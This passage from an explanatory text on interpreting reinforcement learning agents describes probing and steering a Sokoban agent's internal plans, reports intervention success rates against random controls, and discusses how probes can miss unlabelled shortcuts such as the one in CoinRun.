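SCoBots have to be built for inspection from the start. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probe can reveal a lot about an ordinary agent when the probe's directions can also be used to control the agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps, but the agent has no built-in planner or world model.

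Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would keep a plan for each square of the grid. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The labels came from what the agent did later in the episode. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that the network stores for that square.

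The probes did far better than equally small probes on the raw input, but the interventions are stronger evidence than this comparison. The baseline is weak because a probe that receives only one square of the input has no information about the rest of the puzzle.

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. To change the plan for a square, they added the probe's weights for the desired answer, $w_k$, to the square's activations $g$:

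$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Layer | Walking route, probe | Walking route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
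|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the squares on the short route is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probe's vectors worked much better in every comparison, most clearly for boxes in the third layer. Unlike the interventions on IRIS, this experiment used random directions as a control and tested for a specific change in behaviour.

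The result shows that an agent can use the information a probe decodes to make decisions. It doesn't show that an agent can find objects in pixels, because this one received a symbolic grid that already marked the walls, boxes and targets. Running the same test on a slot-based agent would mean finding the toaster's slot, changing "off" to "on" and checking whether the agent still tries to turn the toaster on.

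### Facts that nobody labelled

Bush and colleagues had to guess the two concepts before they could look for them. If the agent also tracks something else, such as which boxes are stuck, these probes wouldn't reveal it. Raman and colleagues choose facts automatically, but from a bank that a person or a language model has to supply.

The main limit on inspecting an agent with probes is that they test only the facts their designer thought to label. The decision tree exposed the Pong shortcut because its list of objects happened to include the opponent's paddle. A researcher who had labelled only the ball and the agent's own paddle could have decoded both from a pixel agent and concluded that it was playing sensibly.

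Testing an agent in a changed environment requires no labels, but someone has to think of the change. Delfosse and colleagues point to CoinRun, a game in which agents seemed to have learned to collect a coin. The coin had always been at the end of the level during training, and the agents had learned to run to the end. Researchers discovered this only when they moved the coin.
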